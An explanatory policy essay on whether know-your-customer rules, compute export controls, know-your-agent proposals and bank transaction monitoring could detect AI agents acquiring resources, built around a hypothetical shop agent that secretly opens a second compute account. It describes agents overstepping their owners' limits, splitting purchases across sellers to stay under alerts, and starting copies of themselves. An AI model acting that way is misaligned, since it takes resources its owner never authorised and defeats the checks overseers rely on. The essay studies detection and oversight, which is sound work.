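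A seller of model access normally records the time of each request, the API key, the model, and the number of input and output tokens, because it needs most of this for billing. It also sets rate limits, which cap the requests or tokens a customer can use in a minute. A customer who wants to run more requests at once may need a higher limit, and the seller will have a record of any increase.

A seller can learn something about how an agent works from these numbers, even without reading the text. Suppose the shop's agent makes five requests and uses 20,000 tokens for each support message. At 1,000 messages a month, it would use 20 million tokens and make 5,000 requests, an average of about seven an hour. If the agent started ten copies of itself to do other work, the seller might see overlapping requests all night and then an application for a higher rate limit.

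The shop might also have launched a chat service for customers in another time zone, which would produce a similar pattern. The seller would need the help desk's message count to tell the two apart, unless it has kept the text and is allowed to read it.

The seller has records of the agent's prepaid balance, API keys and rate limit. An unexplained increase in any of these would be better evidence that the agent is acquiring resources than a night of heavy compute use.

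But a seller has records only for its own service. In October 2025, 78% of the companies in Databricks' data used at least two families of AI models, and 59% used three or more, up from 36% in July. If the shop's agent moved half its work to a competitor's model, the original seller would see the agent's usage fall.

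## How far do know-your-customer rules reach AI agents?

When the shop opened its business account, the bank had to find out who owned the shop and roughly what the account was for. The compute marketplace where the agent opened an account in March may have asked for little more than an email address and a card. US law requires banks to know their customers but puts no general duty to do so on companies that rent out computers. Researchers and officials have tried to extend parts of the duty to computing power, and one US rule has done so since November 2026. They were mostly concerned with huge training runs, foreign hackers and China rather than a shop's support agent.

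### What a bank has to find out

The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects banks to identify each customer and its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), understand the purpose of the relationship, and keep this information up to date. US regulations set broadly the same requirements.

Section 1020.220 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a bank to collect a new customer's name, address and identification number, plus a date of birth if the customer is an individual. The bank must then verify enough of this information to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is.

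When a company opens an account, section 1010.230 also requires the bank to identify everyone who owns at least 25% of the company and one person with significant responsibility for running it. If five friends owned the company equally, each would hold only 20%, so the bank would have to record only the one who manages it. The bank would still have the name of someone it could ask about the account.

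Section 1020.210 deals with the purpose. The bank has to understand the relationship well enough to build a risk profile of the customer, and to update its information when the risk calls for it. When the US Treasury adopted this requirement in 2016, it explained that the purpose may be obvious from the type of customer or account, so the bank doesn't always have to ask. The shop's profile might therefore be no more detailed than "small retailer, everyday business account". A $90 payment for computing fits that description perfectly well. It conflicts with the owner's limit of one cloud account, but no banking rule tells the bank to ask about such limits. (Comparing later payments with the profile is the job of transaction monitoring, which has its own problems.)

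Know-your-customer rules apply to financial institutions, so they cover only some of the companies that keep records of an agent's purchases. The card issuer is a bank and has to know the shop. Card networks deal mainly with banks rather than cardholders. A US law of July 2025 extends bank-style checks to stablecoin issuers, but the checks cover only an issuer's own customers, not everyone who receives a token later. Merchants, cloud providers, compute marketplaces and sellers of model access often ask for some of the same details, mostly to avoid fraud and unpaid bills.

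### A proposal for compute sellers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require sellers of computing power to run customer checks modelled on those banks use. They wanted the government to know who was training the most capable AI models, and to be able to refuse computing power to customers it considered dangerous.

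The duty would begin once a customer's project had used a set number of operations in total. Providers can estimate a project's total from their billing data. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the computation used to train models such as GPT-4. Training GPT-4 cost $50 million by one estimate, more than 500,000 times what the shop's agent spent on the marketplace.

They set the threshold this high because, they argued, watching every AI project would yield "too much information to be useful" and burden the whole industry. They also wanted the government to review the figure regularly, because better algorithms might let developers build a dangerous model with less computation. Providers would keep a running total of each customer's computation and start the checks before it reached the threshold.

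A provider would then record:

- the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered office, directors and tax number
- the names, birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers of key staff and beneficial owners
- a general description of what the computing power is for and, where relevant, who else will use it
- each decision to provide or refuse computing power above the threshold

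Most of this would stay with the provider, which would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a government-defined "high-risk" profile. The profile might include customers who are on a sanctions or export-control list, have strong ties to a country of concern, have unclear sources of funding, or request far more computing power than today's most advanced models need.

Two of the proposed checks come close to what an outsider would want to know about the shop's agent. The provider would look for purchases that exceed the expected scope of the stated project, and for usage that doesn't match the stated purpose. Both checks compare what customers do with what they declared, which the commercial cost alarms don't do. Egan and Heim concede that a provider may struggle to verify what customers say about their plans, since many customers pay for privacy and some services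 make it technically impossible to inspect their data. They suggest starting with the kinds of hardware and billing data used to classify workloads.

In a footnote, they also imagine an AI agent that behaves like a computer worm and seeks out more computing power, perhaps to copy itself. They suggest making sure that anyone who gets access is a legitimate legal entity. That could stop an agent with no lawful customer behind it, but the shop's agent has one.

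The history of bank rules suggests that such duties have little effect unless regulators enforce them. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators didn't enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Compliance is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022. They expect a compute scheme to cost far less because it would cover only a handful of customers. Lowering the scheme's threshold far enough to include small agents would remove that advantage.

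### The cloud rule of January 2024

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, because foreign hackers had been renting American machines. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a requirement that these companies report foreign customers who train powerful models. In January 2024, the department proposed a rule to carry out both orders.

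Under the proposal, a cloud provider would collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number, means of payment and IP addresses, and identify the beneficial owners of foreign companies. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to do the same. Providers would certify their procedures to the department every year. They would also report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking.

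Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the identity checks had no minimum rental size, so a shop in Lisbon that rented one small machine from an American company would have had to go through them. A shop in Ohio would have been exempt, but only once its provider had established that it was American. Most of the required details concern who the customer is and how it pays, so they would be little help in judging whether an agent had rented more than it needed.

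Cloud companies and trade groups objected that the checks would cost too much, especially for small providers, and would push foreign customers towards non-American rivals. They also worried about collecting so much personal data and about conflicts with other countries' privacy laws, and complained that the proposal didn't make clear which AI models it covered. Some doubted that the checks would stop serious criminals. People can get past identity checks by deception at banks too, so this last objection is about how much a partial barrier is worth. The worry about losing customers seems to me more specific to the cloud, since renting a machine abroad is much easier than moving a business bank account there. Egan and Heim wanted international standards partly for this reason.

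Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The 2021 order remained in effect, but the department doesn't appear to have issued a final version of the rule, and a proposed rule isn't legally binding.

### The 2026 rule on rented chips

The Commerce Department later used export controls to address the problem. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS is still collecting public comments.

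According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips but could apparently rent time on them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia, a gap that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to close. BIS had already addressed remote use more narrowly in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule about exports of certain chips to China, which made the recipients' customer checks against unauthorised remote use part of the licence review.

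The November rule applies to hardware. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

TPP stands for total processing performance. For a single chip,

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers it works on.

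An Nvidia H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* implies about the same TPP per chip, since it reports that 790 million TPP under an earlier export rule is nearly 50,000 H100s. The threshold is therefore 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800, or about 760 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's slightly lower estimate of 750.

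| Amount of computing power | H100 chips | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| The one GPU that the shop's agent might rent | 1 | about 15,800 |
| A typical AI server | 8 | about 126,000 |
| The threshold in the November 2026 rule | about 760, or 95 servers | 12 million |
| Small orders exempt from licences under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 | about 1,700 | about 27 million |
| Cap for most countries under the AI Diffusion Rule | nearly 50,000 | 790 million |

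WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new threshold as notably low, because the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government withdrew without ever enforcing, would have exempted orders more than twice as large. The threshold is also low compared with frontier training. The training run in the previous section needed about 130 million chip-hours, which would take 760 chips almost 20 years. But renting 760 chips at $3 an hour each costs about $1.7 million a month, far more than the shop's total spending limit of $400.

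#### Adding up sites and looking past the first customer

A company can't avoid the threshold just by splitting its rental between two buildings. Suppose a firm with a Chinese parent rents 500 H100s at one site and 300 at another, so that neither site reaches the threshold of 760. Under the rule, BIS counts the sites together if they share their computing resources and workloads "as a unified whole", and the total of 800 exceeds the threshold. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that digitally linked sites can count as one if they balance workloads or replicate data. It is harder to say whether a similar method could help with an agent's purchases from many sellers, because those sellers may be unconnected.

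BIS also considers who the computing power is for, not just who signs the rental contract. A data centre might rent chips to a firm in Singapore that has no Chinese owner but trains models for a company in Beijing. The supplier of the chips may still need a licence, because the computing power is for the Beijing company. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the control covers access through intermediaries in general.

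The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre later starts renting chips to a restricted company above the threshold, it must get a licence itself, even if it had no part in importing them. Data centres already doing this have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get one. A bank also updates its customer profile when circumstances change, but under this rule the seller must consider what its buyer's customers might do years after delivery.

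The one notable exemption covers data centres that provide computing power only for systems that recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops. They don't trigger the licence requirement if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. A system that also generates new content doesn't qualify, so somebody has to know what the customer is running as well as who owns the customer.

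#### When a customer won't answer

Suppliers must ask foreign data centres about their customer checks, including whether restricted companies directly or indirectly own or control any of their customers. Suppliers must also record the answers. WilmerHale explains that a supplier is presumed to know of a violation if a data centre refuses to answer or can't. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the refusal as a warning sign that creates this presumption "unless resolved", so the supplier can try to resolve it first.

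A data centre may refuse simply because it has promised its customers confidentiality. The supplier can't go ahead until somebody resolves the question, so BIS doesn't have to work out how often confidentiality is the reason.

This may be the rule's most useful idea for anyone worried about agents. A compute marketplace could hold a new customer's first large purchase until a named person explained what it was for. The marketplace wouldn't have to show that an agent was acquiring resources, and an owner with an honest reason could answer quickly. But some owners would never see the request, and their agents would go without computing power they needed.

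The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale points out that BIS had previously advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and had supported a bill to extend its powers to such services. Congress hasn't passed the bill. According to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, BIS now holds that this kind of rental has been illegal since 2023. That position is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

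### Know your agent

These rules all require information about people and companies. Know-your-agent (KYA) proposals would also require information about the software. A note published by the International Monetary Fund calls for verifiable agent identities tied to legal entities, so that anyone dealing with an agent could find out who is responsible for it. Visa's vetting of the companies behind agents, described earlier, is a step toward this.

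Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, sets out a fuller version with five checks. The last column shows how they might apply to the shop.

| Check | What it asks | The shop's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who operates the agent, and which legal person stands behind it? | The shop |
| Capability | What can the agent technically do? | Answer mail, browse the web, pay by card |
| Authority | What may it do, and within what limits? | Answer support mail for up to $400 a month, with one cloud account and two small machines |
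| Provenance | Which instruction, data and tool calls led to this action? | For the $90 of credit, no instruction from the owner |
| Recourse | Who can stop the agent or dispute what it did? | The owner |

Gong stresses the difference between what an agent can do and what it is authorized to do. The agent was able to open a second account in March because it had a browser and a card number, but the owner hadn't given it permission. Bank KYC has no place to record that difference. A bank may know which employees can sign for the shop, but it doesn't normally know that one of them has given the card to an agent with narrower permissions.

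Gong also suggests matching human oversight to the risk. An agent could make a small payment to an approved supplier on its own, but a person would review payments to new suppliers, unusual amounts and changes to the agent's permissions. The $90 purchase would have gone to the owner for review because the marketplace was new, whereas a rule based only on the amount might have let it through.

But much of the evidence for these checks would come from the deployer. Gong expects the firm to keep records that connect an agent's instructions, limits and payments, and to make them available to auditors or supervisors where required. An outsider would usually have to ask the deployer what the agent was allowed to do, which is little help if the deployer's answer is in doubt. If the deployer had to register the limits with a third party before the agent started work, it couldn't later claim that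 it had always meant to allow a second account. A signed payment mandate already does this to a limited extent.

An agent can also be registered without anyone knowing much about it. Gong cites early studies of ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on a blockchain, that found many entries were placeholders with no active agent. Agents also change faster than most bank customers. If the owner switches to another model or gives the agent a new tool in February, the agent making purchases in March is not quite the one that somebody checked in January.

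### An honest shop with an overreaching agent

Even if every company the agent deals with ran full KYC checks, the agent could still open the second account and load it with $90. The bank, the cloud provider and the marketplace would all have accurate information: the owner's name, proof that the shop exists and a note that it sells things online. The shop isn't on any sanctions list, has no hidden owners and pays its bills.

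Know-your-customer checks look at the deployer, who can be honest without knowing what the agent is doing. Passing them is therefore almost no evidence about the agent. If 99% of shops with bounded agents passed, and 98% of shops with acquiring agents did too (invented figures again), a pass would have a likelihood ratio of 0.99.

Know-your-customer rules are more useful for finding the company responsible for an AI agent than for detecting that the agent is misbehaving. The researchers who investigated the German wiki could trace most of the edits to Microsoft's cloud, but they needed a long chain of clues to get from there to OpenAI. Once somebody had noticed the misbehavior, a verified customer record could have shortened that search by giving the company's name to anyone with the right to see it.

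KYC also hinders an agent that has no person or company behind it. Gong notes that a software agent can't become a customer in traditional finance on its own, because somebody has to go through account opening and accept liability. On many blockchain services, software can hold and spend money without this step. The protection is therefore limited by the weakest checks among the companies willing to sell the agent what it wants.

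The recorded purpose could in principle be more useful than the name if it were as detailed as "two small machines for support mail". Egan and Heim's comparison of usage with the stated project could then work for the shop, but the marketplace would have to collect such descriptions from millions of small customers who may not know what they will need next month.

The agent may also write the description itself. It filled in the marketplace's sign-up form in March, so if the form had asked what the account was for, the marketplace would have recorded the agent's explanation as the shop's. A bank normally gets its answers from a person with authority to act for the business. To get the same assurance, the marketplace would have to confirm the purpose with the owner through a channel the agent doesn't control, and it may not think a $90 sale is worth the trouble.

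## How well does bank transaction monitoring work, and does the comparison hold?

After the shop opens its account, the bank has to keep checking whether the shop's payments fit what it knows about the business. Banks have done this for decades under threat of fines. Their record is probably the best guide to what would happen if cloud providers and payment companies had to watch for AI agents acquiring resources.

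### From customer profile to report

The agent's $90 purchase is too small to follow through this process, so suppose that it sends $6,000 from the shop's bank account to the compute marketplace for prepaid credit. In GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how eleven banks monitor their customers. For the shop, the steps would be roughly these:

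1. When the shop opens its account, staff ask what it does and what activity to expect, such as $20,000 a month in card sales and regular payments for stock, rent and wages. The bank then gives the account a risk rating, which determines how closely it monitors the shop.
2. Software checks each payment against rules such as "flag any payment above $5,000 to a new payee". It may also compare the shop with similar businesses. Small banks often have staff look through daily lists of transactions instead.
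3. The $6,000 payment matches the rule, so the software raises an alert.
4. An analyst looks at the shop's history and may phone the owner. If the payment makes sense, the analyst closes the alert. If not, the bank investigates further.
5. If the bank suspects a crime, or can't find a reasonable explanation, it sends a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US financial intelligence unit.
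6. FinCEN stores the report in a database for investigators to search. Nobody is obliged to open it.

Step 4 might be enough to expose the agent. If the analyst phones the owner and the owner says "I never bought any computing credit", the bank will treat the payment as possible fraud. The report can't alert the owner, because the law forbids banks from telling customers that they have filed one.

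Under 31 CFR 1020.320, a bank has 30 calendar days to file a suspicious activity report after it first detects facts that may justify one, or up to 60 days if it can't identify a suspect. The bank may take a reasonable time to review an alert before this period starts. For urgent matters, such as ongoing money laundering, it must also phone law enforcement immediately. Banks file a separate report within 15 days when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, even if nothing looks suspicious.

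### Seven thousand alerts and nine reports

One community bank in the GAO study reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018. It investigated 60 of them and filed nine reports, or about one for every 780 alerts. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for banks, found that the banks surveyed reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 reports, or about one for every 25 alerts. Much of the difference may come from how each bank sets its rules. GAO also warns that the eleven banks it studied don't represent banks in general.

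A false-positive rate is the share of innocent customers that a bank flags, and neither figure measures that. A report doesn't prove a crime, and an analyst may wrongly close an alert about a real launderer. The figures also leave out launderers who never trigger an alert, so they don't show what share of laundering banks catch.

The hypothetical detector described earlier raised about 112 alerts for every agent that was really acquiring resources. That is better than the bank's one report for every 780 alerts, and many of those reports may not concern a crime. Governments require this kind of monitoring despite its poor ratio of alerts to real cases. The ratio is easier to tolerate because analysts close most alerts without the customer noticing.

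GAO estimated that the eleven banks spent between $309 and $17,773 on each suspicious activity report. The bank at the top of that range filed only two, both about possible fraud involving older customers, and each took around 80 hours. On average, 83% of the banks' spending on suspicious activity went to monitoring and investigating alerts, and only about 7% to writing and filing the reports. This helps explain why estimates of the time each report takes differ. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the Bank Policy Institute told FinCEN in 2024 that its survey had found an average of 21.41 hours, ten times FinCEN's estimate. A critic of FinCEN's estimate complained that it left out the work of reviewing alerts and turning them into cases.

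Even the lowest of these averages, $309, is more than three times what the agent spent on the marketplace. A marketplace that had to investigate $90 purchases this thoroughly would lose money on each one. Small companies would probably find such investigations hardest to afford. GAO found that complying with all the reporting and identification rules cost the three smallest banks about 2% of their operating expenses, compared with less than 1% for the three largest.

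### Who uses the reports?

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, the latter up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Investigators and regulators from 464 agencies ran 2.52 million searches of the database through FinCEN's own tool, and some federal agencies ran another 61 million through their own systems.

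Estimates of how useful the reports are range from 4% to over 90%, depending on what the source counts. The Bank Policy Institute asked banks how often law enforcement contacted them about a report. Europol's *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) looked at how many reports led to further investigation. GAO has counted how many cash reports agencies opened. Other figures count investigators or their cases instead of reports.

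| What the source measured | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity reports that led to an inquiry to the bank, 2017 | 4% (median bank) | Bank Policy Institute, from banks that kept track |
| Reports to EU financial intelligence units that led to further investigation | About 10% | Europol |
| US cash reports opened in FinCEN's portal, 2014–2023 | About 5.4% | GAO, from access records |
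| Criminal tax investigations that began with a bank report or similar filing, 2025 | 11.7% | FinCEN, from tax agency data |
| Criminal tax investigations with such a filing on the main subject, 2025 | 88.6% | FinCEN, from tax agency data |
| Staff at six federal agencies who used the reports, 2015–2018 | More than 72% | GAO, from a survey |

The denominator is the number of reports in the top three rows and the number of cases or investigators in the others. Both kinds of figure can be right. If a country has a million reports and 10,000 investigations, and each investigation uses four reports that no other investigation uses, then 96% of the reports go unused even though every investigation uses some.

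The 4% may also understate use, since an investigator can read a report without ever contacting the bank. But the 88.6% doesn't show that the filings helped. A restaurant may generate cash reports every week, and one of them would count as a filing on the main subject if the tax agency later investigated the restaurant for something else. FinCEN also surveyed about 1,400 users of its database, and 91% of those who search it found the information valuable for detecting and deterring crime. However, FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit what the survey can show, and the 91% probably leaves out people who stopped searching the database because they found it useless.

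The 11.7% figure is more relevant to AI agents because it comes closest to measuring how often reports reveal something new. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank critical of the reporting law, uses this figure to argue that the reports have become less valuable for four years in a row. It attributes the whole 11.7% to suspicious activity reports, but according to FinCEN's breakdown, those reports started only about 10.4% of investigations. Investigators usually already have a suspect and search for records about that person. Similarly, in the German wiki case, somebody noticed odd behaviour first, and records then helped to trace who was responsible.

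### Does monitoring reduce crime?

Pol (2020) argues in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* that laws against money laundering have less than a 0.1% impact on criminal finances. According to the figures behind this argument, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities recover about $3 billion a year from an estimated $3 trillion of criminal money, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

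The $3 trillion figure is a guess, and Pol calls the data poorly validated in an abstract reproduced in Climateer Investing's *Anti-money laundering* (2021). But even if criminals made only $1 trillion, authorities would recover just 0.3% of it. Europol's *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) estimated that EU countries confiscated 1.1% of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014, which is over ten times Pol's figure but still very little.

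Defenders of the laws can reply that recovered money is the wrong measure. If a drug dealer can't put cash in a bank and has to pay a professional launderer 10% to move it, crime becomes less profitable even if the authorities recover nothing. Some criminals may give up on a scheme. The reports can also help convict people whose money has already gone. FinCEN says the FBI arrested 5,957 people in fiscal year 2025 whose names were tied to these reports, but it doesn't say how many the FBI would have caught without them.

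Little evidence supports the deterrence part of this reply. Nazzari and Reuter reviewed research on the worldwide system and found no evidence that the laws had deterred laundering, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025). One reason they give is that the US and other wealthy countries never adopted critical parts of the system themselves, so a complete version might do better. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, describe the US system as expensive and seemingly "far from effective", but say that effectiveness is hard to measure.

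After more than fifty years of bank reports, it is still unclear how well transaction monitoring works, partly because the necessary records weren't kept. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) notes that the US government doesn't collect comprehensive data on financial crime across its law enforcement agencies. These agencies also usually don't track whether bank reports were useful, according to MeriTalk's account of an earlier GAO study. Designers of a similar system for AI agents could avoid this problem by recording, from the first day, what happened after each report.

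### Reforms since 2025

In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule that would judge banks more by results than by "mere technical compliance". FinCEN says that existing rules set no standard for whether a bank's programme is effective, and it wants banks to focus on giving investigators useful information about the most serious threats. Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) notes that the proposal keeps the basic structure of the programmes. Banks would have 12 months to adapt after a final rule, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026). In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators had told banks that they need not document every decision not to file a report.

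Both changes should reduce wasted work, but they would make banks less likely to notice an agent like the shop's. A bank that concentrates on cartels and terrorism will spend less time on a small retailer's odd computing bill. And if analysts don't record why a strange payment turned out to be innocent, nobody can use their reasons to train a better detector.

The EU opened its Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt in July 2025. A single EU rulebook applies from July 2027, and the authority will directly supervise some of the riskiest financial companies from 2028. The Financial Action Task Force revised its standards in February 2025, telling countries to keep their measures proportionate to the risk, partly so that banks don't shut out poor customers. In June it tightened the rules on which details about the sender and recipient must travel with cross-border payments. Those rules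 still exempt card purchases of goods and services, including the agent's purchase of $90 of credit.

None of these reforms concerns AI agents that acquire resources.

### What carries over to AI agents

Comparing behaviour with a declared profile carries over well to AI agents. A declared profile doesn't shift as the customer's spending changes, unlike the baselines behind commercial cost alarms. If the owner has declared two machines, a third still exceeds the profile after six months. But the profile has to be much more detailed than "small retailer, everyday business account".

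A legal duty to report would also give the marketplace a reason to ask about prepaid credit, if regulators enforced it. Banks do face such enforcement. According to GAO, US regulators cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for violations in each fiscal year from 2015 to 2018. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025.

The same pressure encourages banks to report too much, since they can be fined for missing a report but usually face no penalty for filing an unnecessary one. An attorney at the law firm Adams & Reese recalls that many reports described unusual but lawful conduct, often without explaining how it might relate to a crime. This problem would probably be worse with AI agents.

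### A report without an offence

Money laundering is a crime, so an investigator who reads a bank's report knows what to look for, and a court can eventually decide whether the suspicion was right. But it is generally not a crime for an agent to spend its owner's money on more computing credit than it needs. A crime is more plausible if somebody uses a stolen key or a stranger's wallet, but the offence is then the theft rather than the acquisition of extra resources.

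The existing US duty might still cover some of these purchases. A bank must report a payment of $5,000 or more if the payment is unusual for that customer and the bank still knows of no reasonable explanation after looking into it. The $6,000 of credit could qualify even though nobody broke the law. The shop's agent would need more than a year of its ordinary $400 budget to spend that much, though a bank must also add related payments together.

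Lowering the threshold would flag more agents, but also many more innocent customers. FinCEN analyzed the opposite change and found, according to GAO, that doubling both reporting thresholds would have cut suspicious activity reports by 21% and cash reports by 65% in 2018. Suspicious activity reports would have fallen less because many involve large sums. The agent purchases that matter may well be small, so a dollar threshold would work less well for agents than it does for banks.

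It is also unclear who would receive reports about agents. FinCEN's users are mainly police, prosecutors, regulators and national security agencies, and few of them have a reason to look for a shop with an extra cloud account. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to its Office of Emergency Services, and the public can report them too. But the law is about catastrophic risk, deaths and injuries, and it doesn't require banks or compute marketplaces to report customers' purchases. A marketplace that became suspicious today could ask the owner, close the account or do nothing.

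### Too few confirmed cases

Training software to detect laundering from past cases requires knowing which cases were laundering. Banks have filed millions of suspicious activity reports (SARs) but seldom know which ones were right. The American Bankers Association says, "Typically, when a bank submits a SAR to FinCEN, the bank hears nothing more." Software trained on a bank's old reports therefore learns to predict what its analysts found suspicious, which is not quite the same as laundering.

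The shortage of examples to train on is far more severe for AI agents. A model trained on the handful of published incidents would mostly learn details specific to them, such as traffic coming from a large technology company's servers.

One response is to simulate the data. *AMLNet* (Huda, Foo and colleagues, 2025) simulates bank customers using Australian statistics on income and spending. On each simulated day, every customer chooses what to pay for, when and to whom. The software then makes a few customers act like launderers. In one example, a customer splits $19,752 into three payments, each below $9,500. Because the researchers chose who would launder money, every payment is correctly labelled as laundering or not. The dataset contains 1,090,173 transactions, about 0.16% of which are laundering.

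Their detector caught 97% of the laundering in the data they had kept for testing, and 84% of its alerts were correct. The share of correct alerts depends heavily on how common laundering is. Huda and colleagues cite a rate of one laundering transaction in 21,000 at some banks, about 34 times rarer than in their data. If the test data had the same share of laundering as the full dataset, the detector wrongly flagged about 0.03% of innocent transactions. With the same error rates and one laundering transaction in 21,000, a million transactions would produce about 46 correct alerts and 296 false ones, so only about 13.5% of alerts would be correct.

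The researchers also trained and tested the detector on another synthetic dataset, SynthAML, so it may still have learned patterns in the simulated data that don't appear in real customers' transactions.

Researchers could build a similar simulation of shops and their agents, with busy Decembers, retry loops, owners who prepay for a discount, and a few agents that quietly open spare accounts. They could share the data without exposing anyone's purchases. They could also test whether a proposed rule catches an agent that sets aside $50 of credit each month, and drop rules that fail before trying them on real customers.

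But we can't use the simulation to estimate how common such agents are, because its designers choose the number. It also contains only the kinds of acquisition they thought of. If nobody imagines that an agent might collect free trials, the simulation will give the detector no examples of it. The innocent shops are just as hard to simulate accurately, since the false-alarm rate depends on how often real owners do strange things.

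Real AI agents in simulated businesses might be a better source of examples. An experiment like Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' office tests, but with fake cards and cloud accounts, would show what agents buy, and the researchers would know which purchases broke the rules. However, if one or two models produced most of the cases, a detector trained on them might mainly learn to recognise those models. The agents may also behave differently with a real business's money.

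### Minutes and weeks

An agent can open an account and add credit in a few minutes. A bank has 30 days after detecting a suspicious payment to report it, and an investigator may not search for the report until months later. The thieves who used METR's key were active for three weeks, so a report filed on the last permitted day would have arrived after they had finished.

AI could speed up the reviews, but Thomson Reuters expects banks' use of it to bring a surge of reports over the next two to four years, without necessarily improving them. Faster filing wouldn't help much if the reports then waited in a longer queue.

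Banks can act quickly when somebody complains. FinCEN runs a programme that helps victims of online fraud and their banks recover stolen money. In fiscal year 2025 it received reports of $362.6 million in losses, and its partners froze $182.2 million of this, about half. That is far more than Pol's 0.1%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the programme handles only cases in which somebody knows that money is missing and where it went. It can't help an owner who hasn't noticed the agent's $90 purchase.

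The delay matters more if the agent uses its resources at once than if it hoards them. A report 30 days after the agent uses stolen computing power can only help establish what happened, but hoarded prepaid credit may still be there a month later, and the marketplace could freeze it. The wait would also help rule out a temporary cause.

To act faster, a company has to check the payment before it goes through, for example against a signed payment mandate. It wouldn't need to suspect the agent or write a report.

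## What happens when purchases are spread across many companies?

Suppose the shop's agent spends $300 in one month at each of 20 companies that sell computing power or access to AI models. Each company has an alert for new customers who spend more than $500 a month. None of the alerts goes off, even though the agent has spent $6,000 in total, 15 times the owner's declared limit of $400.

Telling the sellers about the $400 limit wouldn't help. Each would compare $300 with $400, get an excess ratio of 0.75 and conclude that the agent was within its budget. Lower thresholds wouldn't help much either. Each seller would need an alert at about $20 to catch an agent that spread slightly more than $400 evenly over 20 sellers, and a large share of honest customers would trigger that alert.

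If the agent paid for everything with one card, the card issuer would have all 20 payments on one statement. Suppose instead that the shop has cards from four banks and a stablecoin wallet, and the agent uses each of the five to pay four sellers. Each bank then sees $1,200 in payments, and nobody outside the shop sees the total.

The owner's limit of one cloud account is easier to check from outside than a spending total, which somebody can check only by collecting every purchase. A seller that knows the shop already has an account can refuse to open another, whatever the agent has spent elsewhere. A payment mandate with a list of payees would likewise stop the purchases one at a time.

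### Honest reasons for having many suppliers

Many honest businesses buy from several sellers, and most companies in the Databricks data use more than one family of AI models. One model may write better replies while another is cheaper for sorting mail. GPUs sell out, so a careful owner keeps an account with a second provider. An agent told to keep costs down might compare prices before every job and end up with accounts at a dozen marketplaces. The shop would still have to explain why it spent $6,000, but the number of suppliers is weak evidence of the reason.

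Splitting is deliberate if the buyer chose the size or number of purchases so that nobody would notice the total. This depends on the buyer's intentions, so the sellers' records may look the same whether or not the splitting was deliberate.

Resellers cause a different problem from splitting, because they combine many customers' purchases into one account. A cloud provider might rent machines in bulk to a reseller, which supplies a marketplace where the shop's agent buys $300 of capacity. If the provider bills the reseller $2 million a month, the agent's purchase is 0.015% of that bill. Nobody in the chain has to hide anything, because each company needs to know only its direct customer to get paid. Two of the agent's 20 sellers might resell machines from the same provider, which would then supply both purchases without knowing that the same agent had made them.

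A deployer may also run many agents. If a company has 15 agents and declares a limit of $400 for each, a total of $6,000 is exactly what it said it would spend. The useful comparison is then

combined excess ratio = total spending ÷ sum of the declared limits

which is 1 for this company and 15 for the shop. An outsider would need to know how many agents the company runs, and that number can change if an agent is able to start copies of itself.

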